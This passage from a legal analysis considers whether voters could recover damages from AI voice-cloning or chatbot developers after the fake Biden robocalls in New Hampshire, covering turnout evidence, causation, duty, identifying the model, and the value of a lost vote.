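Experiments suggest that most ordinary campaign messages barely change turnout. In one, a judge's campaign called voters the day before the March 2006 Republican primary in Texas with an endorsement that Governor Rick Perry had recorded in his own voice. The study covered 463,529 Republican voters, and the call had no significant effect on turnout, according to *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. *The Conditional Effects of Microtargeted Facebook Advertisements on Voter Turnout* (Haenschen, 2023) also found no overall effect from issue ads in a Texas experiment with 871,479 people, though some combinations of message and audience may have had one.

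Some automated calls do affect turnout. *Large-Scale Evidence for the Effectiveness of Partisan GOTV Robo Calls* (Kling and Stratmann, 2022) found that calls urging people to vote in the 2014 midterms added three votes for every thousand people called. If the fake Biden calls had reduced turnout at the same rate, and each of the 9,581 calls had reached a different person, they would have kept about 29 people from voting.

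Messages can also have the opposite of their expected effect. *Email mobilization* reports that emails meant to encourage Floridians to vote in 2016 unexpectedly lowered turnout slightly. In Tennessee, a notice warning people about the state's voter-identification law raised turnout by 1.5 points, according to J-PAL. So a plaintiff cannot assume that an alarming message kept people from voting.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that the same difficulties apply to AI. They write that AI did not disrupt the 2024 elections as predicted, because voters have long-standing loyalties, ignore most of what campaigns send them and rarely change their behaviour in response. They cite an experiment that removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election without affecting turnout. They also worry that attention to AI distracts from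 older threats, such as laws and practices that disenfranchise voters.

Their argument is strongest for messages that try to change people's minds. A false election date only has to reach someone who has no reason to doubt it. None of the turnout experiments above tested an AI-made message, and an interactive call that answers a voter's questions might be more effective than a recording. Still, the evidence suggests that a suppressive campaign will usually reach many people but leave few with a provable loss.

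### Whether the call would have happened anyway

Factual cause is easy to establish against the sender, since there would have been no call without Kramer. ElevenLabs could argue that Carpenter would have used another website, since Pindrop's comparison alone covered more than 100 speech generators.

A voter who blamed the software's design would have to show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the call. That is difficult because Consumer Reports later found that four of six companies lacked basic protections. If one company had refused Kramer, turning to another might have delayed him by less than an hour, and he did not send the calls until the day after he received the audio.

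The voter would reply that a careless company should not escape liability because its competitors were careless too. Courts make an exception to the usual test when, for example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. They can hold whoever started each fire responsible. But both fires reached the house, whereas no other voice company did anything to New Hampshire's voters.

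ElevenLabs' argument would be weaker if most services blocked politicians' voices, because a company without a block would then be harder to replace. A customer could still use a model that runs on a home computer, if it were good enough.

### When a customer's wrong comes in between

A deliberate crime by someone else often relieves an earlier party who was only careless of responsibility. Courts treat this as a question of either proximate cause or whether the earlier party owed the victim a duty. The New Hampshire Supreme Court (2014) took the second approach, repeating that private people have "no general duty to protect others from the criminal acts of third persons". The rule is based on fairness, since people may normally assume that others will obey the law.

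The court recognises exceptions, including one for situations that create "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal misconduct". The most relevant example is *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc* (2003). Docusearch, an internet investigation service, sold a man Amy Boyer's Social Security number and workplace address. He went to her workplace and killed her. The court held that an investigator who sells a client someone's personal information owes that person reasonable care if the sale creates a foreseeable risk of criminal misconduct.

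In 2011 a federal district judge in New Hampshire considered a claim against a gun owner named Secord after a man broke into Secord's camp and took his gun. The judge was confident that the state's highest court would not extend the exception to Secord. He distinguished Secord's case from those in which owners had left guns poorly secured in homes that violent people could enter freely.

A voice-cloning company is closer to Docusearch than to Secord, because it supplies the customer directly and for money. It also supplies something specific to one person, the sound of that person's voice. A company that lets an anonymous customer clone a serving president's voice without any check has created an opportunity for impersonation, and a court could find that voters were among its foreseeable victims. But *Remsburg* concerned a threat to the person whose information the company sold, whereas a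 voter who receives a fake call is neither the customer nor the person whose voice was cloned. Most people who clone a voice have lawful reasons, so a court might not consider the temptation to misuse the service "especial".

The argument is even weaker against the developer of a general chatbot used to polish a false notice. Any literate person can write a clear paragraph, so the chatbot adds little to the opportunity to deceive voters.

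Kramer's acquittal slightly complicates the company's defence, but it probably would not matter much. Courts apply similar reasoning to deliberate wrongs that are not crimes, and Kramer lost the civil case.

Causation is easiest to establish against a developer when its chatbot misinforms a voter by mistake, because no wrongdoer comes between the company and the lost vote. The company could still argue that the voter should have checked with the election office. If that argument succeeded, many states would reduce her damages in proportion to her share of the fault.

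### Identifying the model

A voter also has to sue the right company. In New Hampshire, the detection evidence against ElevenLabs was not conclusive by itself, but Carpenter's confession supported it. The 84% match from the company's own tool does not necessarily mean an 84% chance that its software made the recording, because that chance depends on how often the tool gives similar scores to audio from other sources. Without the confession, a defence expert would have had ample grounds to challenge the evidence.

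Provenance marks could make it easier to trace AI-generated audio to its developer. Some companies attach signed data to a file to identify the software that made it, but anyone can remove the data, and a phone call does not transmit it. A watermark in the sound itself is harder to remove, although a phone line may damage it. Marks help only if they identify the company, since a voter cannot tell whose software was used from a label that just marks the audio as AI-generated.

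Text is hard to trace to a developer. Developers can watermark it by subtly favouring certain words, but a message of 20 words gives a detector very little to measure, and a user can rewrite it. Most detectors for unmarked text estimate whether a model wrote something, not which model, and several models might produce the same sentence about a polling place.

Company logs are the best evidence if they still exist. ElevenLabs reportedly used its records to find the account behind the Biden audio, and a log could also show the script, the time and any warning from an automatic filter. A plaintiff who knows only the sender can sue that person and demand the account details, which may lead to the developer. But a company may delete its records before anyone asks for them, and if the sender ran the model on their own computer, the developer may have no records at all.

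American courts have occasionally relaxed the requirement to identify the maker. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES sue several manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its share of the market. Market-share liability would be hard to justify for AI. The DES manufacturers sold the same drug and so created the same danger, but voice companies may differ in whether they check for consent.

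### What a lost vote is worth

Even if the voter proves all of this, tort law does not usually compensate people for a lost vote, though it sometimes does for emotional distress. Courts have nevertheless allowed people to claim money for a lost vote since *Ashby v. White*, an English case of 1703.

In *Nixon v. Herndon* (1927), a Black resident of El Paso, Texas, sued for $5,000 after election judges turned him away from the 1924 Democratic primary under a state law that barred Black voters. Texas argued that the matter was political and not for a court. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes called that objection "little more than a play upon words", since a political act could cause "private damage". The U.S. Supreme Court revived the lawsuit but did not award him any money.

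The U.S. Supreme Court limited damages for the loss of constitutional rights in *Memphis Community School District v. Stachura* (1986). A Michigan school had suspended a teacher after parents complained about films he had shown in a lesson on reproduction. The trial judge told jurors that they could add damages based on the importance of the constitutional rights the teacher had lost. The Court rejected that instruction because juries have no sound way to value a right in the abstract and could use such awards to punish unpopular defendants.

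In a footnote, however, the court explained why the voting cases were different. Nixon had lost the chance to vote in a particular election. That was a real injury, and a jury could compensate it even though it was hard to measure. Lawyers call such awards presumed damages. The court quoted a 1919 appeals-court decision that left the amount to the jury because every juror "has personal knowledge of the value of the right". The justices did not fully endorse the old cases, adding "whatever the wisdom of these decisions".

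These precedents help a voter suing a developer but do not settle the matter. Nixon sued the officials who had refused him a ballot, and *Stachura* interpreted Section 1983, which applies to people exercising government power. A judge would have to extend them to an ordinary negligence or product claim against a private company. That seems reasonable, because the voter loses the same thing whoever is to blame, but no known ruling has done so in a case about AI.

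The company could also cite Saint-Marc's report, which described further interference with the New Hampshire voters' rights as "not compensable". But she was explaining why the voters needed an injunction as well as money, and her phrase does not imply that someone who has already lost a vote should receive nothing.

The lawsuit might not be worth bringing even if the court were sympathetic. If the fake Biden call kept 29 people at home, and a jury valued each vote at $1,000, the amount New Hampshire's election laws set for a violation, the damages would be $29,000. Hiring experts to identify the software could cost more than that.
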